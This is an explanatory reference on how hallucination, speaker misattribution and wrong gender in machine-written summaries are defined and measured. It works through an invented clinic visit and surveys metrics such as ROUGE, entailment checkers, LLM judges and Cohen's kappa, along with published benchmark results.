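# Measuring hallucination, speaker misattribution and wrong gender in machine-written summaries

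## What are the three errors, and how is a measure of them judged?

Automatic summarisation uses a program to turn a long text or recording into a short account of it. The program is now usually a large language model, a system that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text on request. People use the summaries as meeting minutes, records of customer calls, or notes in a patient's file after a visit to the doctor. A reader who relies on a summary may never see its source, the original text or recording, and so has little chance of noticing where the two differ.

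This reference covers three errors. A hallucination is content in a summary that the source contradicts or does not support. Role misattribution means crediting a statement, act or attribute to the wrong participant, by name or by role (such as doctor or patient). The third error is wrong gender, which takes two forms. A gender mistake is a gendered word that conflicts with what the source or the person has stated, and a gender assumption is a gendered word for someone whose gender the source does not give.

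All three errors appear in medical notes. *Beyond human ears* (2025), a review of the risks of AI note-taking in clinics, describes notes that record examinations that never happened. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), clinicians who correct such drafts reported wrong pronouns and words assigned to the wrong speaker. As a result, some drafts got a patient's history wrong, for instance by giving the patient a spouse's transplant status.

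### An invented visit and its summary

Suppose a patient called Robin sees a Dr Lee about a sore knee. Dr Lee asks, "How long has the knee been hurting?" Robin answers, "Two weeks. I'm the only woman on my roofing crew, and I don't want to be off the ladders for long." Dr Lee asks whether Robin is taking anything for it. "Ibuprofen, most evenings," Robin says. "Would a brace help?" Dr Lee says, "It might. Try one, and come back in three weeks if it still hurts." Robin has said she is a woman, but nobody has mentioned Dr Lee's gender.

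A program then produces this summary:

| Sentence | Error |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Robin has had knee pain for two weeks, since a fall. | Invented fact: nobody mentioned a fall |
| 2. Robin works on a roofing crew and does not want to be off the ladders for long. | None |
| 3. He takes ibuprofen most evenings. | Gender mistake: Robin is a woman |
| 4. Dr Lee asked whether a brace would help. | Swapped speaker: Robin asked |
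| 5. She told Robin to come back in three weeks if the knee still hurts. | Gender assumption: nothing in the visit gives Dr Lee's gender |

The summary has four errors in only five sentences, which keeps the arithmetic below short. It also leaves out Dr Lee's advice to try a brace, an omission that will matter for one of the definitions.

### What counts as support

Much later work builds on the definition of hallucination in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a study in which annotators marked up one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. Under this definition, a summary contains a hallucination if it has a span of words that the source document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count.

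They then divided hallucinations by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source. One system, for example, called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", though the article mentions him as a likely candidate for the office. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the source does not contain, such as the first name "Nigel" for a politician whom the article calls Zac. More recent papers, among them *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), tend to define intrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict the source and extrinsic ones as those that add to it. The two definitions usually classify a hallucination the same way, but not always. Maynez and colleagues classed "former London mayor" as intrinsic even though, on their own account, the article merely fails to confirm it.

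In Robin's summary, the fall is extrinsic, and so is "she" for Dr Lee, because nobody gave Dr Lee's gender. "He" for Robin contradicts her own words. The swapped question uses only material from the visit but attaches it to the wrong person, which contradicts the source if we treat the transcript as a complete record of who asked what.

The exemption for anything inferable matters a great deal in medicine, where a note is supposed to turn a patient's words into clinical terms and working diagnoses. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a study from the clinical documentation vendor Augnito, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) had a language model check notes from 100 visits claim by claim. When told to flag whatever the transcript did not state outright, the model found an average hallucination rate of 35.2%. The researchers then rewrote the instruction to accept paraphrases and reasonable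 medical inferences, and gave the model medical reference works to consult. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

Both changes were made together, so the fall may not be due to the definition alone. A matching average also does not establish that the model and the humans flagged the same claims. Still, the notes had not improved between the two figures. If Robin's summary had contained "probable strain from ladder work", it would have been flagged under the strict instruction but might well have passed under the lenient one.

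### Faithfulness and truth

Whether a source supports a summary is separate from whether the summary is true. Agreement with the source is usually called faithfulness, and agreement with the world is called factuality. If Robin's knee has really been hurting for a month but she said two weeks so as not to seem careless, "for two weeks" is faithful but false. If she did fall but forgot to mention it, "since a fall" is still a hallucination, even though it is true. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, call this a factual hallucination. Their example is a summary that correctly describes Belfast as a city of the United Kingdom, although the article does not.

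Qi and colleagues worked with news and assumed that the articles were true, so a summary faithful to its article could not be false. That assumption is not safe for conversations. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, a study of summarised chats between people and an AI assistant, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) therefore told their annotators to check only whether a summary agreed with the conversation, even where the conversation contained errors of fact or logic.

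Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus on whether true additions are errors, and were themselves willing to accept background knowledge that made a summary better. They found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were wrong, though the systems they tested are long out of date. Accepting true additions seems reasonable for a news digest but is harder to defend for a medical note, because its reader takes "since a fall" as something the patient reported.

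Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, want every evaluation to specify a reference world (what counts as true), a view (which part of that world the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). In their example, a user gives a model a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies general question answering might not, because it is true.

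In Liu and colleagues' formal version, every claim in an output is true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. This definition is narrower than that of Maynez and colleagues, who would count Robin's fall as a hallucination simply because the transcript doesn't support it. Under the formal version, the claim about the fall is false only if the rules treat the transcript as complete, as Liu and colleagues treat the article in their summarisation example. Otherwise the claim is unknown and isn't counted.

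Evaluators need to name the source of truth because it can change how they judge a pronoun. Suppose a summary calls Dr Lee "she" and Dr Lee is a woman. If the transcript doesn't give her gender, evaluators who check only the transcript will still record "she" as an assumption. If the clinic's software also holds a staff profile with her pronouns, and the evaluators count that profile as part of the source, they will mark "she" as correct.

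### One category inside another

The visit does not support the sentence "Dr Lee asked whether a brace would help", so by the definition above, the swapped speaker is a hallucination as well as a misattribution. Both gendered pronouns are also unsupported, so they count as hallucinations too. A "hallucination rate" therefore depends on which of these errors it includes. If only invented facts count, 20% of the sentences in Robin's summary are faulty. Adding the swapped speaker raises the rate to 40%, adding the gender mistake to 60%, and adding the gender assumption to 80%.

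Published studies fall at different points along this range. Ramnath and colleagues include swapped speakers and assumptions about a speaker's identity among their hallucinations. *Don't Believe Everything You Read* (Vakharia, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), which tagged summaries of messenger chats word by word, also counts missing information, so it would count the brace advice absent from Robin's summary. Its annotators assigned 878 error tags, including 386 for missing information and 212 for wrong references, mostly cases where one person appears in place of another. Without those two categories, the count for the same summaries would be 280.

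Other researchers assess the errors separately. The criteria in *Optimizing the role of human evaluation in LLM-based spoken document summarization systems* (2024) cover unsupported information and wrong attribution in separate questions. In *Zero-shot Conversational Summarization Evaluations with small Large Language Models* (2023), Manuvinakurike, Sahay and colleagues asked raters three yes-or-no questions about each summary, one each for hallucination, wrong roles and wrong gender.

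*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the general point that what a benchmark measures depends on the definition chosen. Definitions can also overlap. If a report gives a hallucination rate of 40% and a misattribution rate of 20%, adding them to get 60% may count every swapped speaker twice.

### Units of counting

A rate also needs a denominator. Here are the same five sentences under five units:

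| Unit | Number in Robin's summary | Faulty if only the fall counts | Faulty if all four errors count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) |
| Sentence | 5 | 1 (20%) | 4 (80%) |
| Claim, with genders written out | 12 | 1 (8%) | 4 (33%) |
| Mention of a person | 6 | 0 (0%) | 3 (50%) |
| Word | 55 | 3 (5%) | 7 (13%) |

A claim is a single statement that can be true or false by itself. The first sentence holds three of them: Robin has knee pain, it has lasted two weeks, and it began with a fall. Splitting text into claims takes judgement, and Liu and colleagues treat it as a design decision that evaluators have to make explicit. Splitting can also hide gender errors. An annotator or a program could easily rewrite the third sentence as "Robin takes ibuprofen" and "she does so most evenings", which removes the wrong pronoun before anyone has checked it. Split that way,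 Robin's summary has ten claims, two of them faulty, and both gender errors are lost.

A mention is any word or phrase that refers to a person, here "Robin" three times, "Dr Lee" once, "He" and "She". Counting by mention suits gender and attribution errors because each mention is a place where one could occur. But the choice of denominator is debatable, since one gender mistake could be reported as one in six mentions, one in two gendered mentions, or one in one gendered mention of somebody who had stated her gender. Counting by mention also misses the fall.

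The simplest unit to score is the whole summary. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues, 2025) gave each meeting summary a yes or no for gender mistakes and another for gender assumptions. Usually, a summary counts as wrong if it contains at least one bad sentence. Under that rule, Ramnath and colleagues found at least one hallucination in 70.3% of 192 summaries, although each type of error, when present, typically affected only one or two sentences.

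The rule also penalises length, so a system that writes longer summaries will look worse even if its sentences are no more likely to contain errors. If every sentence independently has a 5% chance of containing an error, about 23% of five-sentence summaries will be faulty (1 − 0.95⁵), compared with 64% of twenty-sentence summaries (1 − 0.95²⁰).

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), which brought existing collections of annotated text into one format, shows that counting words and counting summaries can give very different hallucination rates for the same data. In one set of older news summaries, human annotators had marked 46.6% of the words as hallucinated, and 91% of the summaries contained at least one such word. In another set, from newer models and annotated under different guidelines, the share of words was 3%. Word counts also depend on where annotators decide an error begins and ends.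 When Huang and Lane tested a prompted language model as a detector, its marks overlapped with 74.9% of the passages that humans had marked, but often had different boundaries.

### Scoring a measure against human labels

Researchers test whether a program detects an error by comparing its output with labels from human annotators. For example, annotators might find 5 faulty summaries among 100, and the program might flag 23, including 4 of those 5.

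Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of faulty items that the program catches, here 4 of 5, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound items that it passes, here 76 of 95, also 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so it is 80% too.

Plain accuracy, the share of all items that the program gets right, is also 80% in this case, but it is a poor measure when errors are rare. If 5% of summaries contain an error, a program that passes every summary has an accuracy of 95%. Its sensitivity is zero and its specificity is 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Ramnath and colleagues chose balanced accuracy because their yes and no labels were similarly uneven.

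Balanced accuracy also doesn't show what share of the flags are right. Only 4 of the program's 23 flags are, a precision of 17%, so a person checking them will mostly be reading sound summaries. Many studies therefore report F1, which is twice the product of precision and sensitivity divided by their sum, or 0.29 here. F1 depends on the unit of counting. The detector that Huang and Lane tested, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, averaged 0.50 by word and 0.69 by sentence across six kinds of task.

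Some programs give each summary a score instead of a flag. Researchers then usually report the correlation between these scores and human scores, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the two rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ignores scale, so a program that reports half the true number of errors in every summary correlates perfectly with the truth.

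Correlation can also relate an error to people's overall opinion of a summary. Across 286 summaries, Manuvinakurike and colleagues found that the overall rating had a correlation of −0.71 with hallucination and −0.18 with wrong gender. They took the second figure to mean that raters were more forgiving of wrong gender. That may be right, but a correlation depends on both how much an error matters to raters and how often it occurs. An error found in very few summaries can lower only a few ratings, so its correlation will tend to be weak even if raters hate it.

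### Agreement between annotators

All of these scores treat the human labels as correct. The usual check on that is to have two people label the same items and see how often they agree. Some agreement will come about by luck, and Cohen's kappa is meant to remove it:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals the level expected by chance, and negative when it is below that level.

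Suppose two annotators each flag 5 of 100 summaries, and only 2 summaries are flagged by both. Each annotator flagged 3 that the other passed, and both passed the remaining 92. They agree on 94 of 100, so p_o is 0.94. By chance, both would flag a summary with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and both would pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so p_e is the sum, 0.905. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

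Kappa depends a lot on how rare the error is, which is why 94% agreement can give a kappa of only 0.37. If the same annotators had still disagreed on 6 summaries in 100 but had jointly flagged 47 and jointly passed 47, p_e would be 0.5 and kappa 0.88. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show the effect with two vets who judged whether dogs' eyes were fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the eyes were fit. When the researchers rebalanced the data by hand, keeping agreement at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77.

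Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), it can arise because one outcome really is very common or because at least one rater favours one label. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* (2024) argues that kappa's chance term wrongly assumes that raters always guess, and that kappa therefore tends to understate agreement on a rare category.

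The objection is reasonable, but in the worked case the 94% is surely the more misleading number, because almost all of it comes from summaries that neither annotator flagged. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on each label separately. For the flags, agreement is 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of items that both annotators flag, b is the number that only the first flags, and c is the number that only the second flags. With a = 2 and b = c = 3, agreement is 40% on faulty summaries and 97% on sound ones.

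An adjusted kappa that assumes evenly balanced labels, 2p_o − 1, would be 0.88 for the same annotators, but that figure alone would not show that they mostly disagree about which summaries are faulty. The counts are also so small that kappa would have been 0.58 if the annotators had agreed on 3 of their 5 flags instead of 2.

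## How do automatic metrics look for unsupported content?

Labelling summaries by hand is slow and expensive, so many published hallucination figures come from automatic metrics, programs that score a summary without a human reader. Some compare the summary only with a reference summary written by a person. Others compare it with the source, as the definition of a hallucination requires.

### Word overlap and embedding similarity

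ROUGE, which dates from 2004, counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Dividing the count by the length of the summary gives precision, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall. Papers often report the F1 score, which combines the two.

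Suppose the reference is "Mohit asked Darlene about the test" and a program writes "Darlene asked Mohit about the test". Both sentences contain the same six words, so ROUGE-1 is 1.0. They share two of their five pairs of neighbouring words ("about the" and "the test"), so ROUGE-2 is 2/5, or 0.4. The longest series of words they share in the same order, allowing gaps, has four words ("asked about the test"), so ROUGE-L is 4/6, or about 0.67.

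A correct paraphrase does worse on all three:

| Program's sentence | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darlene asked Mohit about the test | No | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Darlene got a question from Mohit about the exam | Yes | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Invented facts lower ROUGE, but so do true facts that the reference leaves out. If the reference is "Robin has had knee pain for two weeks", adding the invented detail "since a fall" to an identical summary lowers ROUGE-1 from 1.0 to 0.84. Adding "and takes ibuprofen" instead, which is true, lowers the score by the same amount.

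*DialSummEval* (Gao and Wan, 2022) gives a real example. In a short chat, Ola is running late and expects to be free by 8, and Kurt replies, "Sure no prob, call me". The human reference says that Kurt wants Ola to call. A summarisation system wrote that Kurt would call Ola, but its summary still got a ROUGE-1 of 0.69, well above the best average any system had reached on that collection of chats. Both summaries also call Ola "her", although the chat doesn't give Ola's gender. A metric that scores summaries against the reference counts that shared assumption as a match.

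BERTScore measures how similar words are instead of requiring exact matches. A language model called BERT turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in context. The program then pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. This helps with paraphrase, since "exam" can now match "test". It helps much less with detecting the swap, because "Mohit" and "Darlene" each still have a close match in the other sentence.

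### Entailment and question answering

An entailment model takes two passages and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. To check a summary, researchers use the source as the first passage and the summary as the second, so they don't need a reference summary.

SummaC (2022) compares the source and summary sentence by sentence. Its simplest version scores how strongly each source sentence entails each summary sentence, keeps the best score for each summary sentence, and averages those scores. FactCC (2020) instead gives a classifier the whole source with one summary sentence at a time. Gao and Wan scored summaries by the share of sentences classified as consistent. DAE, a related metric, tests the grammatical relations within a sentence, such as who is the subject of "asked".

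Matching single sentences works better for news than for conversation. During Robin's visit, Dr Lee asks whether Robin is taking anything, and Robin answers, "Ibuprofen, most evenings." No single turn supports the summary sentence "Robin takes ibuprofen most evenings", so a program that scores each turn separately could easily flag it even though it is true. AlignScore (2023) compares larger chunks of the source, so a question and its answer are more likely to stay together.

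Question-answering metrics check whether questions about the summary get the same answers from the source. FEQA (2020) hides a name or another specific detail in a summary sentence, has one model write a question about the hidden words, and has another model answer it from the source. The score falls if the answer differs from the hidden words. QAGS (2020) has a model answer each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source, and compares the answers.

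These metrics can in principle catch a swapped speaker. Hiding "Dr Lee" in the summary sentence "Dr Lee asked whether a brace would help" gives the question "Who asked whether a brace would help?" The answer is Dr Lee in the summary and Robin in the transcript. But the metric catches the error only if one model generates that question and the other answers it correctly from the transcript. A gender assumption is even easier to miss. "She told Robin to come back in three weeks" is likely to produce questions about who has to come back and when, and both answers match the source.

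SummaQA instead draws its questions from the source and answers them from the summary, so it is better suited to finding omissions than additions. QuestEval draws questions from each text and answers them from the other.

### How the older metrics did on chats and meetings

Researchers built and tested most of these metrics on news. Gao and Wan tested how well they work on conversation, using 100 messenger-style chats, each with 13 machine-written summaries and one human reference summary. Three students rated all 14 summaries of each chat from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including consistency, meaning agreement with the facts of the chat.

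Each metric has two correlations with the consistency ratings. The system-level correlation uses each system's average over all the chats, so it describes how well the metric ranks systems. The summary-level correlation compares summaries of the same chat and is then averaged over chats, so it is closer to what someone needs to find a bad summary.

| Metric | Method | System level | Summary level |
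| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-1 | Word overlap | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| BERTScore (F1) | Embedding similarity | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| FactCC | Entailment | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAE | Entailment | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| FEQA | Question answering | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| QuestEval | Question answering | 0.85 | 0.39 |

QuestEval ranked the systems well but was much weaker on individual summaries. FEQA, a metric designed to measure factual consistency, did worse than plain word overlap at both levels. Gao and Wan suspect that the entailment metrics performed poorly because they were trained on texts very unlike chats.

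ROUGE-1 also scored the least consistent system in these ratings slightly above the most consistent one. The most consistent system copied the three longest messages from each chat. Its average consistency rating was 4.39, marginally above that of the human references, because copied messages keep their original wording. The least consistent system, an early neural network, was rated 1.57, but its ROUGE-1 score was 0.329, compared with 0.304 for the copying system.

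Meetings are harder still. *What's under the hood* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024) used 35 meetings from a collection whose transcripts average about 9,000 words. Four graduate students marked which of eight types of error each summary contained, including hallucination and wrong references, which covers statements credited to the wrong participant. For one summarisation system, LED, they also rated how much damage each error did. The researchers then compared these labels with the metric scores.

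A useful metric should fall as hallucination rises, so its correlation with hallucination should be clearly negative. The most negative correlation for any metric was −0.13, and the correlation was 0.05 for ROUGE-1 and 0.10 for BERTScore. When the researchers used the severity ratings, QuestEval and BLEU, an overlap metric from machine translation, rose with hallucination, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.35. For wrong references, the correlation was −0.07 for ROUGE-1 and 0.16 for QuestEval. ROUGE-1 had a stronger negative correlation with missing information, at −0.40, which makes sense because it counts how much of a reference summary is present.

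Kirstein and colleagues argue that overlap metrics can miss an invented detail because the summary may still share most of its wording with the reference. They suggest that QuestEval can miss it because the generated questions are not probing enough.

The positive correlations are weak evidence that BLEU and QuestEval score hallucinated text higher. They are based on 35 summaries from one system, and about four of the 80 correlations in the severity analysis would pass the usual significance test by chance. Wrong references were also rare in that system's output, which limits any correlation with them. The lack of a clear negative correlation is more informative because it holds for all ten metrics. It is also a reason for caution about QuestEval's 0.85, which came from ranking systems of very uneven quality on short chats and is little evidence of whether the metric can find a hallucination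 in the minutes of a long meeting.

### Tracking hallucination without finding false statements

Newer entailment models do better, at least on short texts. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) tested metrics on hotel highlights, which are one-line selling points that a language model writes from a hotel's description and reviews. They had no reference highlights, so they compared each highlight with the description.

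Their main test used 120 highlights. Thirty people judged whether each one contained no error, a hallucination, a contradiction, or both. The researchers dropped everyone who missed an obvious planted hallucination, which left 19 to 22 judgements per highlight. They used the share of people who reported a hallucination as the human score, so a highlight counts as worse if half the raters reported a hallucination in it than if a tenth did.

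They compared rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. The entailment score from a recent model, ModernBERT, had a correlation of −0.67 with the share reporting a hallucination. The sign is negative because more entailment should mean less hallucination. An older entailment model had a correlation of only 0.08, and nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1. Counting how many of the highlight's words appear in the description did almost as well as ModernBERT, at −0.63. Similarity between whole-text embeddings from the LaBSE model did poorly, at −0.12. The researchers attribute this to the highlight and its description sharing a subject, which keeps their similarity high even when the highlight contains a small unsupported detail.

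In a second test, two people marked the errors in each of 496 highlights and sorted them into three types. Non-checkable content is absent from the description, misleading content takes something out of context, and incorrect content contradicts the description or gets a name or number badly wrong.

| Score | Share reporting hallucination (120 highlights) | Non-checkable (496) | Misleading (496) | Incorrect (496) |
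| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | −0.67 | −0.23 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Word overlap | −0.63 | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Contradiction | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The bottom row uses the same ModernBERT model's estimate of whether the highlight contradicts the description. This metric hardly responds to incorrect statements either, although it should be the best of the three at finding them.

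A metric can therefore look good on hallucination overall and still be nearly useless for finding plainly wrong statements. This matters because a swapped speaker resembles the incorrect type, with words that come from the source but are combined wrongly. Schmidtová and colleagues also found that incorrect statements were the type most likely to have a higher business impact, such as a guest's complaint.

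The −0.04 correlation doesn't prove that entailment models cannot recognise a contradiction. The two tests used different highlights and different labels, and the labels in the second were bad. Only 24% of its annotators passed the attention checks, and when experts from the company reviewed a sample, slightly over half of the marked passages contained no error. Noisy labels pull every correlation towards zero. The drop from −0.67 to −0.23 for non-checkable content, the type nearest to an ordinary hallucination, gives a rough idea of how much. Incorrect content was also rare, at 7% of highlights. Still, the study provides no evidence that a metric chosen for its −0.67 correlation will catch a contradiction.

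### Checkers in use now

By 2026, metrics from before 2022 have mostly fallen out of use for detecting hallucination, although ROUGE is still used as a general score for summaries. The main detectors are now small classifiers trained specifically to check a text against a source, and large language models prompted as judges.

The classifiers developed from the entailment models. A major obstacle was the shortage of human-labelled training examples. MiniCheck (2024) got round this by using GPT-4 to write examples with deliberate errors. HHEM, from the company Vectara, returns a score between 0 and 1 for how well a source supports a summary.

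Some checkers give one verdict on the whole summary. Others first have a language model split the summary into claims, then check each one, as in Augnito's study of medical notes. A third kind marks the unsupported words, as GPT-5 mini did in Huang and Lane's tests. Marked claims or words are more useful to a person correcting the summary because they show where to look.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared a range of checkers with human labels on four sets of summaries. AggreFact has summaries from models that predate ChatGPT. RAGTruth has output from GPT-4 and others of its period, and TofuEval has summaries of meetings. FaithBench has summaries by ten later models. The figures below are balanced accuracy on whole summaries, where 50% is guessing:

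| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlignScore-large | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% | 58.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |

All four checkers do fairly well on the older summaries, but AlignScore performs close to chance on two of the other three sets. How well a checker does on old models' summaries is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on those from newer models, whose errors tend to be subtler.

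FaithBench is a harder test than ordinary use because it deliberately picked articles whose summaries existing checkers, including HHEM-2.1-Open, had disagreed on. Without the FaithBench column, HHEM's average is about 70%. However, HHEM's training data included part of RAGTruth, which should have raised its score on that benchmark.

Splitting summaries into claims did not reliably help. It raised HHEM's balanced accuracy on FaithBench from 52.6% to 66.7%, but lowered it on the meeting summaries from 69.4% to 60.9%. A short claim is easier to compare with a source than a whole paragraph is. But if one flagged claim fails a summary, each additional claim adds another chance of a false alarm, which may explain the lower accuracy on the meeting summaries.

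FaithJudge achieved the best result on FaithBench, 84.0%. It shows a language model other summaries of the same article in which humans have marked the errors. The improvement is large, but the method works only for sources whose summaries people have already annotated. It can therefore rank new models on a fixed test, but it can't check notes from new clinic visits.

### A public leaderboard

Vectara has used HHEM since 2023 to run a public leaderboard of how often language models hallucinate when they summarise. According to *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), the leaderboard had covered more than 160 models by then. Vectara later replaced the test with a harder one that uses more than 7,700 unpublished articles on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sport.

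Vectara asks each model to summarise an article in no more than 20% of its length, using only what the article contains and inferring nothing. A commercial version of HHEM then scores each summary, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals don't count towards this rate, so Vectara also publishes an answer rate to show which models keep their hallucination rate low by declining difficult articles.

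When the new version launched, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then new and much more capable, had 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Their developers have since released newer models, so these figures don't show how the best systems of late 2026 perform.

Hallucination rates were much higher than on the old leaderboard because the test had changed. The old articles had a median length of about 217 words, while some of the new ones run to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Vectara reports that longer articles generally produce higher rates. This may be partly because longer articles allow longer summaries, and counting by whole summary penalises length.

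Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, tested the open version of HHEM and found an average balanced accuracy of 65.8%, which is a reason to read such low rates with caution. If most of a model's summaries are sound, a checker that flags only 3.3% of them must pass about 97% or more of the sound ones. With a balanced accuracy of 65.8%, it would then catch at most about 35% of the faulty ones (2 × 65.8 − 97). The commercial version may well be better, but Vectara's announcement gives no accuracy figure for it.

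The ranking might still be right even if the rates are too low, as long as the checker misses a similar share of every model's errors. That share may differ between models, because they write differently and make different mistakes. The articles also aren't conversations, so a low rate is weak evidence that a model won't credit Robin's question to Dr Lee.

### Why one study counted 75% as hallucinated

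*From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) reports that up to 75% of the content in summaries of conversations was hallucinated, and up to 45% in summaries of news. These figures are far above the leaderboard's, even though the models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both leading products at the time. Most of the difference comes from what the researchers counted.

The researchers gave five models two to ten documents at a time and asked for bullet points about one subtopic. The documents were machine-written from lists of facts, which the researchers call insights, so they knew in advance which insights a perfect summary would contain. A language model then compared each bullet point with the relevant insights. The hallucination rate is the average share of bullet points that match none of those insights.

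The denominator is therefore the bullet point, and the standard of comparison is a list of wanted facts instead of the source. Suppose the subtopic is Robin's treatment, and the list has two insights: Robin takes ibuprofen most evenings, and Dr Lee suggests trying a brace. A program writes four bullet points:

| Bullet point | Does the visit support it? | Does it match an insight? |
| --- | --- | --- |
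| Robin takes ibuprofen most evenings. | Yes | Yes |
| Dr Lee suggests trying a brace. | Yes | Yes |
| Robin and Dr Lee discussed treatment. | Yes | No: too general |
| Robin works on a roofing crew. | Yes | No: off the subtopic |

By this method the hallucination rate is 50%. By the definition of Maynez and colleagues it is zero, because the visit supports all four.

Belem and colleagues found that this was the usual situation when they read more than 700 bullet points themselves. Fabrications made up 0% to 9% of the errors in news summaries, depending on the model and the task. Misrepresented details, such as one person's opinion presented as a general fact, made up another 9% to 37%. Most errors were either uninformative statements, such as a restatement of the subtopic or a closing "takeaway", or content that broke the instructions by being redundant or off the subtopic. A single bullet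 point could fall into several of these categories. The researchers describe the models as fairly faithful to the documents.

That breakdown covers news, so it doesn't show how much of the 75% for conversations was fabricated. Another reason to expect a high figure for conversations is that many insights in them combine several facts, such as a doctor's question and the patient's answer, so a bullet point often covers only part of one. Whether these partial matches counted as correct changed the results by around 30% for conversations and less than 5% for news. The researchers counted them as correct, so a stricter rule would have produced a higher rate.

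Another of their experiments comes closer to testing for invented content. They asked models to summarize a subtopic that the documents never discussed, and told them to reply "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway in up to 79% of cases, and GPT-4o in up to 44%. These percentages measure failures to decline rather than invented facts, because a model could have filled its summary with true statements about something else.

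## How is it measured whether a summary credits the right speaker?

ROUGE and similar metrics tend to miss a swapped speaker, so some researchers have people or language models check ordinary summaries for this error. Others swap speakers on purpose and test whether a system detects the swap.

### Why conversation invites the error

A news article usually names a person in the same sentence as what that person did. In a transcript, the name is a label at the start of a turn, and a single fact may be spread over several turns, as with Robin's ibuprofen. A summariser also has to replace "I" and "you" with names, and the right names depend on who is speaking. Ramnath and colleagues argue that earlier methods for evaluating conversation summaries, mostly extended from methods for news, don't account for either problem.

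Some chats are even harder to summarize correctly because a speaker refers to herself in the third person. *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a child called Freddie asks when Nanna is coming to visit, and Winnie, who is Nanna, replies that Nanna has broken her leg. One system wrote that "Winnie's Nanna" had broken her leg, treating Winnie and Nanna as two people.

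### Early counts

The first counts come from small language models that are now outdated. In *Capturing Speaker Incorrectness*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021) had people check 100 summaries that one such model, BART, wrote of messenger-style chats. Only 47 were correct, and nearly half of the rest, about a quarter of all the summaries, had speaker errors. In one chat, Molly offers a spare concert ticket, Hannah turns it down because she doesn't like the band, and Anna eagerly accepts. According to the summary, neither Hannah nor Anna likes the band.

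Wang and colleagues took 150 chats from the same collection, each with four machine-written summaries and one by a person. Two annotators checked every summary, and a third decided where they disagreed. Depending on the model, 36% to 50% of the machine-written summaries had at least one factual error, as did about 17% of the human ones. The two most common types of error were a wrong subject or object (who did what to whom) and a wrong detail such as a date or place. Three of the models were versions of BART adapted for conversation. They had better ROUGE scores than plain BART, but their error rates were around 10 percentage points higher.

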